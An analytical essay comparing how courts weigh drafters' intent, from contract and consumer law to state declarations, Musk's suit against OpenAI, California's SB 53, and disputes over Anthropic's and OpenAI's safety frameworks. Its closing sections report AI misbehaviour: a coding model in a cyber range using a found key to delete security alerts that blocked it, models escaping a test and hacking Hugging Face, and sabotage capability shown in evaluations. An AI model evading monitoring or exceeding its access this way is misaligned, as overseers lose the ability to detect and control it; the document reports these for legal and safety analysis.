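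The ruling goes further than ignoring an undisclosed intention. The general partner had sent the memorandum to investors before they joined, so in that respect it is better evidence than many committee reports. The investors argued that it didn't support the general partner anyway, and the court saw some merit in that argument. The best defence of the ruling is that the general partner controlled the agreement and could have put the same explanation in it. The court left open whether investors could sue over misleading statements in such a memorandum. If they can, only the investors could use it as evidence against the other side, much as Lord Steyn wanted ministers' statements to be used only against the government.

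The people who controlled the general partner also argued that they had bought it after the agreement was written and, like the investors, had accepted its terms as they stood. The court rejected this argument because the general partner was still the same legal entity, so its new management could not avoid responsibility for unclear drafting by attributing it to someone else.

One objection to contra proferentem is that it does not show what anyone meant. The United States Supreme Court made this point in *Lamps Plus v. Varela* (2019), where an employee wanted to bring a group claim under an arbitration agreement that his employer had written. The agreement was ambiguous about group claims. The Court held, five to four, that contra proferentem could not establish that the employer had consented to them, because the rule applies only after a court has failed to find the parties' intent.

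That fairly describes the rule as a last resort in ordinary contracts, but the Delaware court uses it earlier and for a different purpose. It holds unclear wording against the party that could most easily have avoided it, which gives future drafters a reason to be clear. Delaware courts have also applied this approach to people other than outside investors. According to the law firm Morris James' *Court of Chancery Interprets Confusing Indemnification Provision*, the partnership in *Stockman v. Heartland Industrial Partners* had made an ambiguous promise to cover legal costs, and in 2009 the court read that promise against the partnership.

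Courts give little weight to a drafter's private intention even where contra proferentem does not apply. Learned Hand, the judge who defended Congress's reliance on its committees, wrote in a 1911 contract case that a party would be held to the usual meaning of its words even if twenty bishops proved that it had meant something else, except in cases of mutual mistake and the like. The bishops' evidence would not be enough because it concerns only one party's intention. Courts do generally accept an unusual meaning that both sides shared, or one that one side intended and the other knew about and went along with.

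### The reasonable consumer

American consumer-protection law gives almost no weight to the drafter's intention. In a 1983 policy statement, the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive advertising, said it asks whether a claim is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances. The claim must also be material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. If the seller aimed the claim at a particular group, such as children or doctors, the Commission asks how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. A seller can break the law without meaning to deceive anyone. If reasonable consumers could understand a claim in two ways and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one.

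*Kraft v. FTC* (1992) illustrates the test. Kraft advertised that each of its cheese slices was made from five ounces of milk, and stressed the importance of calcium. The statement about the milk was true, but processing removed about 30% of the calcium. An appeals court upheld the Federal Trade Commission's finding that the advertisements implied a slice had as much calcium as five ounces of milk, regardless of what the advertising team had meant by "five ounces."

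Consumers suing under state laws face a similar question. In *Williams v. Gerber* (2008), a federal appeals court considered a toddlers' snack whose packaging showed oranges, peaches and other fruit, although its only juice came from white grapes. Gerber relied on the accurate ingredient list on the side. The court replied that reasonable consumers need not check the small print to discover that the front of a box is misleading, which is roughly how the House of Lords treated the back of the shipping document. But the same appeals court held in *McGinity v. Procter & Gamble* (2023) that a back label can clarify an ambiguous front label. So an author's explanation can count if it reaches readers along with the claim and does not contradict it.

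The test serves a different purpose from contract interpretation. A court that finds an advertisement deceptive may order the seller to stop or to pay without deciding what the seller had bound itself to do. The test also works less well when readers differ widely in what they know, because an engineer and a pensioner may both be reasonable and still understand a technical promise differently.

### Declarations by states

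International law gives the author's intention much more weight. Australia and New Zealand sued France in 1973 over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific. France refused to take part in the case, but in 1974 its president, foreign minister and defence minister all publicly announced that the atmospheric tests planned for that year would be the last. In *Nuclear Tests* (1974), the International Court of Justice held by nine votes to six that these statements bound France, so there was nothing left to decide.

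In the Court's view, a state binds itself by a public declaration if it intends to be bound, even if nobody accepts the promise or gives anything in return. Because such a promise limits a state's freedom, judges should interpret it restrictively, which is nearly the reverse of contra proferentem.

The judges could not know what French ministers privately had in mind, so they inferred an intention from the ministers' words, the publicity and the circumstances. They found a legal promise even though France had never told them that it meant to be bound and Australia had said that it did not regard the first announcement as a firm undertaking. The Court also held France only to the terms of that promise. When France resumed underground tests in 1995, New Zealand tried to reopen the case, and the Court refused because the 1974 judgment concerned only tests in the atmosphere.

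The Court was more reluctant in *Burkina Faso v. Mali* (1986). Mali's president had told a journalist that his government would accept a commission's ruling on the border even if it put the line through Bamako, the capital. The Court declined to treat this as binding because Mali could have made an ordinary agreement with its neighbour if it wanted to commit itself. France, by contrast, had been addressing the whole world and had no obvious partner for a treaty.

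In 2006 the International Law Commission, drawing on these cases, adopted ten guiding principles on unilateral declarations. A declaration binds a state if it is public, shows a will to be bound, uses clear and specific terms, and comes from someone with authority to commit the state, such as a head of government or a foreign minister. Judges interpret it by looking first at the text, together with its context and the circumstances in which the state made it. If the scope of the obligation is in doubt, they read it narrowly. The state cannot revoke the promise arbitrarily. Whether a revocation is arbitrary depends partly on how far others have relied on the promise and whether circumstances have fundamentally changed.

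The Court gave the most weight to the author's own account in *Fisheries Jurisdiction (Spain v. Canada)* (1998). In May 1994, Canada filed a new declaration accepting the Court's power to hear cases against it, except in disputes about its conservation measures for vessels fishing in a part of the north-west Atlantic beyond its own waters. The same day, the government introduced a bill to let officials act against foreign vessels there. In March 1995, Canadian officials boarded the Spanish trawler *Estai* on the high seas, and Spain sued.

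Spain argued that the exclusion covered only measures that were lawful under international law, and that the Court should read any doubt against Canada as its author, under the rule of contra proferentem. The Court rejected both arguments, finding that contra proferentem had no role, and held by twelve votes to five that it could not hear the case. It read the words in a natural and reasonable way, with due regard to what Canada intended when it filed them. For evidence of that intention, it looked at ministers' statements, parliamentary debates and a government press release, all of which showed that Canada had added the exclusion to keep disputes about the new law away from the Court.

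The International Court consulted the drafter's speeches to its own supporters and then found for the drafter, which would surprise an American investor. One justification is that the Court's power depended on Canada's consent, as it had on Bahrain's in the dispute with Qatar. If the judges had stretched Canada's acceptance beyond what Canada meant to concede, they would have been inventing that consent. Spain had also given nothing for the declaration, while the investors in *SI Management* had paid for their rights. The exclusion was not entirely one-sided either, because states accept the Court's jurisdiction reciprocally, so Spain could have relied on the same exclusion if Canada had sued it over the same kind of dispute.

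The readers also differ, because foreign ministries employ lawyers who can follow a debate in Ottawa, but few retail investors or shoppers could do the equivalent. The Court had relied on foreign governments' access to domestic documents in *Anglo-Iranian Oil* (1952), when it used an Iranian law to confirm what Iran had meant by its declaration. Britain objected that the law was a purely domestic document, but the Court answered that Iran had published it and that other governments had been able to read it for about twenty years.

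Canada's statements were also public and dated from the time of the declaration, ten months before the *Estai* incident. None of these cases supports a state that produces a confidential memo after a dispute has begun. The two models differ mainly on how hard readers should have to look for an explanation and who should benefit if the meaning is still in doubt. The case for favouring the author is strongest when the author gave up a freedom and got nothing in return. It weakens once other people have paid for the promise or changed their plans because of it.

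### Musk's suit against OpenAI

Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI involved a promise that the parties had never set down in one document. Musk co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015 and gave it about $38 million. In 2024 he sued the company, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. He claimed he had given the money on the understanding that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit and make its technology open source. At an early hearing, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers asked why he had no written contract. She said it was "just a lot of money" to invest "on a handshake" (Fortune, 2025).

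Musk's main claim was that his gifts had created a charitable trust, which OpenAI then breached. Under California law, such a trust requires the donor to express an intention to create it, so the donor's expressed intention is the one that counts here. The table lists the main records, as two of the court's orders describe them.

| Record | Who wrote it, and who could read it | Content |
|---|---|---|
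| Emails, June 2015 | Altman and Musk, to each other | Altman proposes a nonprofit "for the good of the world"; Musk replies "Agree on all" |
| Certificates of incorporation | OpenAI, in official filings | Charitable purposes; no "private gain of any person"; OpenAI will seek to open source its technology "when applicable" |
| Emails, September 2017 | Musk and Altman, to each other | Musk threatens to stop his funding unless the others commit to the nonprofit; Altman writes that he is still enthusiastic about that structure |
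| Notes, autumn 2017 | Brockman, for himself | He writes that they cannot claim to be committed to the nonprofit |
| Draft terms and announcement, 2018 and 2019 | Altman, to Musk | Plans for a for-profit subsidiary with capped returns; Musk does not reply to either |

In *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused to stop OpenAI's restructuring before trial. She found the emails "highly suggestive" but not enough by themselves, and called whether a trust existed a "toss-up". OpenAI had evidence that Musk himself had considered making it a for-profit company. She discussed the certificates mainly to decide whether stopping a breach would serve the public, and agreed that it would if a trust existed.

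The strongest emails date from September 2017, when Musk had already given much of the money. An assurance made then cannot set the terms of his earlier gifts. It could matter only for what he gave afterwards, which was mostly rent for OpenAI's offices. The 2015 emails are better timed but vague. The certificates are public and more formal, but the phrases "seek to" and "when applicable" give OpenAI considerable discretion over open source, and a promise that a nonprofit will have charitable aims does not plainly rule out a for-profit subsidiary.

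OpenAI then asked the judge to decide the case without a trial, arguing that Musk had only donated to its general purposes. She refused in the *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). She held that a donor does not have to add special conditions if his purpose already matches the organisation's mission, and that whether Musk had attached his two terms was a disputed question of fact. The order also quotes a Microsoft executive who wondered in 2018 whether OpenAI's big donors knew of its commercial plans, and who could not imagine that they had funded an open effort so that it could become a closed, for-profit one. He was not a party to the gifts, but his reaction is some evidence of what an informed outsider took OpenAI's public mission to be.

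After he and Altman had assured Musk about the nonprofit, Brockman wrote in his private notes that if they became a for-profit company within three months, "then it was a lie". Musk had never seen these notes, so they could not change what the assurances meant. But in California a promise can be fraudulent if the person making it does not intend to keep it, and a private note is about the best evidence of what that person intended. OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk had not believed the assurances, since he testified that he had begun to suspect in 2017 that he was being "swindled".

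According to Fortune (2026), Musk dropped his fraud claims shortly before the trial, so the jury never had to decide them. Two of his original twenty-six claims remained: breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. OpenAI's lawyers told the jury that he had donated without conditions.

On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. According to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), they stopped at the first question on the verdict form. Their verdict was only advisory, but OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Judge Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day. The International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives the cut-off as August 2021 for the first claim and August 2022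 for the second. Musk filed in August 2024, nearly five and a half years after OpenAI announced its for-profit subsidiary.

Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and announced that he would appeal (The Decoder, *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"*, 2026). Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether the emails and certificates amounted to a binding promise, or what that promise would have required.

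## What binds an AI developer to its safety framework, and what records show what its drafters meant?

Musk had to rely on emails and corporate filings, but a California statute now covers one kind of promise AI developers make, the safety framework. Since January 2026, it has required the largest developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

### What a framework contains

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, adopted one of the earliest frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The first version (Anthropic, 2023) sorted models into "AI Safety Levels", loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for dangerous germs. Anthropic placed its own model, Claude 2, at level 2. A level 2 model might offer information about biological weapons, but too unreliably to be useful. A level 3 model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or show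 early signs of being able to copy itself without human help. For level 3, Anthropic listed the security it would need before training such a model and the precautions it would take before releasing one. It also promised regular tests to detect in time whether a model was approaching the next level.

A company's staff write its framework, sometimes with outside help. Anthropic thanked ARC Evals, an AI testing group now called METR, for advice on the first version of its framework. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the chief executive and a staff member called the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of the directors.

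An AI developer's staff roughly correspond to the drafters of a statute, its directors to the legislators who adopt it, and regulators, customers and the public to its readers. But a legislature includes opponents who can object to a misleading explanation, and it leaves the courts to decide what its statutes mean. At Anthropic, by contrast, the Responsible Scaling Officer both helps propose the text and makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application".

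### What California requires

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law on 29 September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the full text. Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must describe in their frameworks how they approach ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous, the safeguards they apply and their use of outside assessors. The Act lets each developer decide where to set the thresholds and which safeguards are good enough, and the state can then penalise it for not following its own framework.

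| Duty of a large developer | Does its state of mind matter? |
|---|---|
| Write a framework and publish it | No |
| Comply with the framework | No; the Act makes no exception for honest mistakes |
| Publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification | Not for the deadline, although the justification is an account of the company's reasons |
| Report a critical safety incident within 15 days | Only because the 15 days start when the company discovers the incident |
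| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, how it manages that risk, or its compliance with the framework | Yes; the ban does not apply to a statement made in good faith that was reasonable under the circumstances |

Suppose a framework promises outside testing before the company "deploys" a model with dangerous biological capabilities. The company gives such a model to twenty business customers without that testing, then announces that it has followed its framework. When challenged, it produces an old memo in which the drafters wrote that "deploy" meant release to the general public. In the dispute over its GPT-5.3-Codex model, OpenAI made a similar argument about what it had intended.

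The memo is good evidence that the announcement was honest. But the announcement must also have been reasonable, which depends partly on what readers would take "deploy" to mean. If the state instead accuses the company of failing to comply, honesty is no defence. The memo could help only if a court accepted that the drafters' intent determines what the framework requires. (The Act has its own definition of "deploy", which would probably cover the twenty customers, but it defines the word for the statute and not for the company's document.)

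Under California's SB 53, a court can impose a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. This might let a judge be more lenient about an honest mistake, although that is not stated in the Act. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk also covers smaller frontier developers, but they are not named in the penalty clause. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for a penalty. Customers and investors must rely on other law, such as the rules on deceptive advertising, which SB 53 leaves in place.

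The duty to comply covers only the current version of the framework, which a developer may weaken if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The Act sets no standard for how good the justification must be. The deadline also seems to allow a period when the version in force differs from the one on the website.

A copy of the California Legislature's *California § 22757.12* (2025), which contains most of these duties, showed no amendments as of May 2026. In August, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the Act after its own models had escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wanted developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own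 cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that it also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. Neither proposal concerns the duty to follow a framework or the good-faith exception.

### The legislative history of SB 53

If SB 53's wording is unclear, a court may consult the records of how the Legislature made it. California's judges have been unusually explicit about which records they accept. In *Kaufman & Broad v. Performance Plastering* (2005), a plastering company asked the California Court of Appeal to consider several documents about a 1998 change to the tax code. The judges complained that lawyers often submitted unsorted papers the size of a telephone book, and published two lists to stop the practice.

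The court accepts the different versions of a bill, predecessor bills, committee reports, hearing transcripts, floor statements and the digest that the Legislature's own lawyers write for each bill. It refuses a legislator's private files and press releases, letters urging the governor to sign, and papers by unknown authors. Generally, a record must help show the view of "the Legislature as a whole". The plastering company submitted a fact sheet that seemed to give the personal view of the bill's author. The sheet came from a committee's file, but the court refused it because nothing showed that the other legislators had received it. This test is for deciding which records a lawyer may submit, while the American ranking of sources is for deciding how much weight each record gets.

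Enrolled bill reports are on the accepted list, though they fit the test badly. A state agency writes them to brief the governor on a bill that both chambers have passed. The judges thought that such reports could not reflect the Legislature's intent, and that using them gave the executive too much influence over what statutes mean. They accepted them anyway because the California Supreme Court had relied on one in *Elsner v. Uveges* (2004).

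SB 53 has ample legislative history that would pass the test. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), it followed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which the Legislature passed in 2024 and the governor vetoed. A California State Assembly committee analysis lists later amendments to SB 53 that replaced "safety and security protocols" with frameworks that only large developers need, lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million, and exempted reasonable statements made in good faith from the ban on misleading statements. The Legislature therefore considered when good faith should excuse a developer and added that excuse to only one of the duties, which supports reading the duty to comply as strict.

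Other records would not help a court decide what the Legislature meant by SB 53. A California Legislature analysis names three advocacy groups as the source of the bill, but a court would ignore their private letters to its author. Governor Gavin Newsom's signing statement came after the Legislature had finished. It would be of little use anyway, because the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* says he used it to describe the law as a blueprint for other states.

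Even an acceptable record can mislead. The digest for California's *SB 53* describes a duty to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework, but the enacted section also requires developers to "comply with" it. The digest is probably just a loose summary. The section is clear, the penalty clause repeats the duty, and under *Kaufman* a court may use legislative history only to resolve an ambiguity. These points weigh against any argument a developer might make from the digest that the Legislature never meant to make compliance compulsory.

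The Act also begins with findings, including that developers had already published frameworks voluntarily but some were not reporting enough to protect the public. It requires courts to interpret the Act liberally to achieve its purposes. The Legislature voted on these passages along with the rest of the text, so a judge who shares Scalia's objection to committee reports can still use them.

### The records behind a framework

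The legislative history of SB 53 can help a court decide what it means to "comply" with a framework. But the court would need the developer's records to find out what the developer meant by the framework's own words.

| Record | Author and date | Who can read it | Nearest legislative counterpart | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier versions and change log | The company, at each revision | Anyone | Earlier versions of a statute | The company need not negotiate a change with anyone who opposes it |
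| Launch announcement | The company, at adoption | Anyone | A committee report | It explains a finished decision to readers, not a proposal to adopters |
| Staff members' public explanations | One employee, before or after adoption | Anyone | A sponsor's speech, or a later statement of intent | Colleagues rarely correct it in public, and the speaker may not have drafted the text |
| Drafts, memos and board approvals | Staff and directors, before adoption | Only people in the company | The papers members receive before a vote | The public, to whom the company made the promise, never sees them |
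| Later reports on models and their risks | The company, after adoption | Anyone, apart from redactions | A later statement of intent | The author is describing its own compliance |

Earlier versions of a framework are usually the best evidence of what its drafters meant, because the company adopted each one and readers could rely on it. They are also easy to compare, but the reader has to find the right one, and new versions can come quickly. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, less than five months after version 3.0.

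*Kaufman* is a poor guide to the internal papers because its test concerns what the adopters knew. A memo that every director read before approving the framework would easily pass, but it would show nothing about what the public could have understood, which is the objection to the park company's memo. Such papers may still help show whether a company's statement was honest or which version was in force on a given day. They are also a little less secret than they used to be, because SB 53 forbids developers to punish employees responsible for managing critical safety risks who tell the Attorney General about a suspected violation of the Act.

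The Act has probably made the later reports more reliable too. Before 2026, a developer that misdescribed its safeguards mainly risked embarrassment and perhaps a consumer-protection suit. Now it also risks a penalty under SB 53. Under the Act's 30-day rule, developers must also publish a justification when they change their frameworks. This justification is better evidence of why the company made the change than of what the old wording meant.

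### What Anthropic wrote about pausing

Anthropic's policy has left an unusually full record on whether the company had promised to stop developing more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind.

In the first version of its safety framework, Anthropic wrote that following the scheme "implies that we commit to pause the scaling" of its models, or delay releasing them, whenever it could not meet the safety requirements for the next level. In a footnote, it said that when measuring how much danger a model added, it would not count other companies' models as part of the background risk, because a catastrophic risk from their models would not make a catastrophic risk from its own acceptable.

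Anthropic's public statements agreed with the policy's text. In its launch announcement, the company said that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety could not keep up. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its response to the British government, it called the commitment to pause perhaps the most notable part of the policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version before the change, still began by describing "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

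The commitment had exceptions. The first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI recklessly. A footnote to the 2024 version added that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones. But Anthropic would not have needed these exceptions if its promise had always depended on what rivals did. Justice Brewer's argument in *Holy Trinity* had the same weakness, because the statute would not have needed to exempt lecturers and singers if it had covered only manual labor, as he claimed.

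Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced the general promise with two narrower ones about highly capable models. Under the first, Anthropic will delay development as needed if it has a clear lead over competitors and cannot yet make a strong argument that the risk is contained. Under the second, it will delay if it has strong evidence that all relevant competitors can make such an argument and its own safety measures do not yet match theirs. Anthropic turned its more ambitious safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that it could not commit to following them alone.

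### How Anthropic explained the change

In the introduction to version 3.0, Anthropic acknowledged that the previous policy had "committed" it to keeping risks acceptable whatever other developers did. It said it changed this because, if it paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) added that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that the safeguards for the highest levels might be impossible for one company to achieve. It had left those levels largely undefined and could have defined them in a way that made them easier to meet, but it decided that this "would undermine the intended spirit of the RSP". It amended the text openly rather than claiming that the old words had always meant something weaker.

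Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the new version, gave a somewhat different account in a personal post on the day of its release, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky 2026). He writes that he helped METR develop the general idea of such policies in 2023, and that a voluntary pause was never one of the core goals. METR had suggested at the time that developers include escape clauses in case reckless rivals rushed ahead. He calls the old promises "implied unilateral commitments" and wishes the original policy had given less of an impression that it contained them. He also thinks they had bad effects. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes one such effect: Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that it had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could force a very costly pause.

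Karnofsky's account is a later statement of intent and not especially strong evidence of what the 2023 policy meant. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi points out that Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made the commitments. He was more like someone who drafted a model law and explained years later what he had hoped legislatures would do with it. His concession that Anthropic was responsible for the impression of a binding promise deserves more weight because it goes against his employer's interest.

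Karnofsky adds in a footnote that people give different accounts of what changed because they understood the goals differently when Anthropic adopted the original policy. Max Radin made a similar argument about legislatures. A company's board can adopt a policy without its staff agreeing on what the policy is for.

Some readers disputed his account in the comments. One wrote that Anthropic employees had told them on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Ulysses. In reply to similar complaints, Karnofsky said he could not recall encountering such promises firsthand. A court applying a test like *Kaufman*'s would exclude such private conversations, which are also hard to verify. If the commenter remembers them correctly, though, some of the company's staff read the text as the public did.

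Another objection was that nobody has committed to pausing if they can change the commitment at any time. Karnofsky answered that the revision had been long and difficult, and that he had started pushing for it a year earlier. A legislature can also repeal its statutes, and they are binding until it does. The objection is stronger against a company, because the people who would lose from a pause can remove the promise first. But the objection concerns how long the promise would last, not what it required. The versions and announcements before 2026 agree on what it required, and Anthropic describes them the same way in version 3.0.

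SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic made the change, but the company treats the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and addresses the Act in other documents, including its Frontier Compliance Framework. If a court accepts that division, the Attorney General can penalise Anthropic for breaching those documents but not the policy. The Attorney General could argue that the policy also fits the Act's definition of a framework, which covers documented "protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". Even if that argument failed, the ban on misleading statements would still apply to Anthropic's public statements about how it manages those risks, including those in the policy.

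## What happened when OpenAI relied on the intended meaning of its safety framework?

On 5 February 2026, nineteen days before Anthropic replaced its promise to pause, OpenAI explained what it had meant by an awkward passage in its own safety framework, without changing the text. The passage is about safeguards for powerful models that OpenAI uses inside the company. The explanation appeared in the safety report for a new coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, which seemed to need safeguards that OpenAI was still building.

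### The cybersecurity row

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High threshold in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by carrying out a complete attack on a reasonably well-defended target. A table lists the harm that could follow at each threshold and, in the next column, the safeguards OpenAI will require.

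For High cybersecurity capability, the column on harm contains two risks. Such models could automate existing kinds of cyberattack and greatly increase their number. And "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", a model that could get past the company's monitoring or its sandboxes (sealed-off environments for running software) could leave OpenAI unable to track and control every other danger. The column on safeguards has four entries:

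- security controls that meet a High standard;
- safeguards against misuse, to the same standard, for external deployment;
- "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment (Appendix C.2) for large-scale internal deployment";
- contributions to better policies and tools for cyberdefence.

Misalignment here means that the model itself, rather than a malicious user, acts harmfully or evades control. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out, without human direction, a series of actions long enough for something like a serious cyberattack. The framework uses the words "in conjunction with" in its column on risks, but its column on safeguards doesn't mention autonomy.

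### The note in the system card

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), this was a precaution. OpenAI had no definitive proof that the model had reached the High threshold, but could not rule it out because the model had passed all three of the company's cybersecurity tests.

That decision seemed to require the safeguards against misalignment. In section 5.2.1.5 of the card, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". Readers could take it to require these safeguards for any internal deployment of a model with High cyber capability, however little autonomy the model had. OpenAI's "intended meaning" was that the safeguards are required when that capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. OpenAI promised to make this more explicit in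 future versions of the framework.

The note is a later statement of intent, with most of the usual weaknesses. OpenAI wrote it nearly ten months after publishing the framework and cited no draft, memo or board paper from 2025 showing that anyone held this view at the time. The explanation also reduced OpenAI's own obligations. In the same section, OpenAI described GPT-5.3-Codex as one of the models it had already deployed internally, so the explanation came after the conduct it was supposed to justify.

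In OpenAI's favour, it raised the problem itself in a public document on the day it released the model. It could have left the note out if it had hoped nobody would compare the two columns.

OpenAI could also have amended the framework before the release. The framework is overseen by its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders. The group reviews proposed changes, and the chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision. SB 53 would have allowed the change if OpenAI had published it with a justification. But an amendment applies only from the day a company adopts it, while a statement of what the words had always meant also covers the weeks or months before, when staff were already using the model.

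If a later version puts the condition in the safeguards column, that change will not settle what the 2025 version required. Courts have the same difficulty with amended statutes. OpenAI said in advance that its amendment would clarify the rule, but it would probably have said so even if it were changing the rule.

### Whether the wording is ambiguous

The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking its framework and therefore SB 53. Nolan (2026) reported the accusation in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* five days after the release. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework and said it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53".

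Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, disputed that the criteria were ambiguous. He wrote that OpenAI seemed to be calling them ambiguous instead of updating its plan before the release or admitting that it had not followed the plan. He said he had read the documents and added, "it doesn't look ambiguous to me." The Supreme Court's majority and Justice Breyer had a similar disagreement in *Arlington* about whether the statute was clear. The question matters because, if the text is clear, OpenAI's appeal to its intended meaning is an attempt to change the text.

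OpenAI has a reasonable argument from purpose. Of the three High rows, only the cybersecurity row calls for safeguards against misalignment, and its only stated reason is a risk that depends on long-range autonomy. OpenAI headed the last column "risk-specific safeguard guidelines", and elsewhere in the framework it explained that it chooses safeguards by first identifying the plausible ways a risk could come about in a particular deployment. If a model cannot act alone for long, the misalignment risk is not plausible, so safeguards against it are unnecessary.

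Suppose the town's park rules had the same format. Under "risks", the council writes that motorcycles could hit walkers after dark. Under "safeguards", it writes that motorcycles must have a working headlamp. A rider without a headlamp arrives at noon and argues that the council was worried only about the dark. The warden can answer that the council made no exception for daylight. The council may also have had a good reason not to make one, since a warden checking headlamps at the gate cannot know when a rider will go home.

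OpenAI had a similar reason to leave autonomy out of the safeguards column. It had made long-range autonomy a "Research Category" in 2025, rather than one of the areas it tracks fully, because its threat analysis was not yet mature enough. A careful drafter might well avoid making a safeguard depend on a capability the company did not know how to measure. The literal reading therefore serves a sensible purpose too, though OpenAI's drafters may not have reasoned this way.

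Three features of the text also count against OpenAI:

- Its drafters did put conditions in the safeguards column when they wanted them. They limited one safeguard to external deployment and another to "large-scale" internal deployment, but limited neither to autonomous models.
- In a separate table, OpenAI wrote that if a model has long-range autonomy and is High in any tracked area, it will require a safeguards report on misalignment. On OpenAI's reading of the cybersecurity row, that row mostly repeats this rule. On the critics' reading, the row adds something, because it covers models that are good at hacking but not known to be autonomous.
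- Appendix C.2, which the row cites, describes how OpenAI could show that it has adequate safeguards against misalignment. The first way is to show that the model lacks the capability to act autonomously. If the requirement applied only to autonomous models, OpenAI would rarely be able to use this method for a model that was High in cybersecurity.

None of the three is conclusive. The appendix covers all the tracked areas and is expressly illustrative, so it may contain methods of little use in a particular row. Drafters also repeat themselves, as the congressional staff surveyed by Gluck and Bressman admitted. The text still favours the critics, perhaps by less than Calvin suggests. A reader who started with the column on risks could honestly reach OpenAI's interpretation.

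The note is also some evidence for the critics, because OpenAI wrote in it that the wording "could give the impression" that the safeguards apply regardless of autonomy. If its own staff noticed this only "recently", after having the document for most of a year, outsiders could hardly have guessed that the company meant something narrower.

### Whether the model was autonomous

OpenAI's reading still required the safeguards if GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities based on proxy evaluations", and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

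OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it did not have "robust evaluations and thresholding for long-range autonomy", so it had to rely on proxies such as TerminalBench, which measures how well a model completes tasks by typing commands into a computer. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI therefore could not prove that the model lacked autonomy. It also argued that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped international rankings for completing tasks autonomously. The argument about proof is much better than the one about rankings, which are weak evidence by themselves because the best model on a list may still fall short of a threshold.

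OpenAI published evidence on both sides in the same system card. In its Cyber Range, which tests whether a model can carry out complete attacks on simulated networks, GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded at least once in 80% of the scenarios, up from 53% for the previous Codex model. OpenAI thought this suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still making progress on hard problems after tens of hours.

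One incident in the Cyber Range is especially relevant to the risk in the framework that models could bypass monitoring services. The model had set off security alerts, which should have stopped it from completing the task. It then found a key in a log, used the key to get into the system that held the alerts, and deleted them. After OpenAI closed this gap, the model kept trying similar things without success. The model had bypassed monitoring, although only in a simulation that was supposed to test hacking.

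On the other hand, the model solved none of the security company Irregular's multi-stage scenarios, which required planning under realistic constraints. In Irregular's other tests, the model often gave up or asked for hints, contrary to its instructions. The Cyber Range also had no defenders to disrupt an attack and fewer distractions than a real network. OpenAI had no evidence that the model was inclined to sabotage its work or copy itself out of the company.

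Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found little covert misbehaviour by GPT-5.3-Codex but a strong ability to sabotage AI research when told to. It warned that this ability might reduce confidence in safety arguments "that rely primarily on inability". OpenAI's argument about autonomy is of this kind. However, Apollo's tests used short tasks, so they do not show that the model could manage a long campaign.

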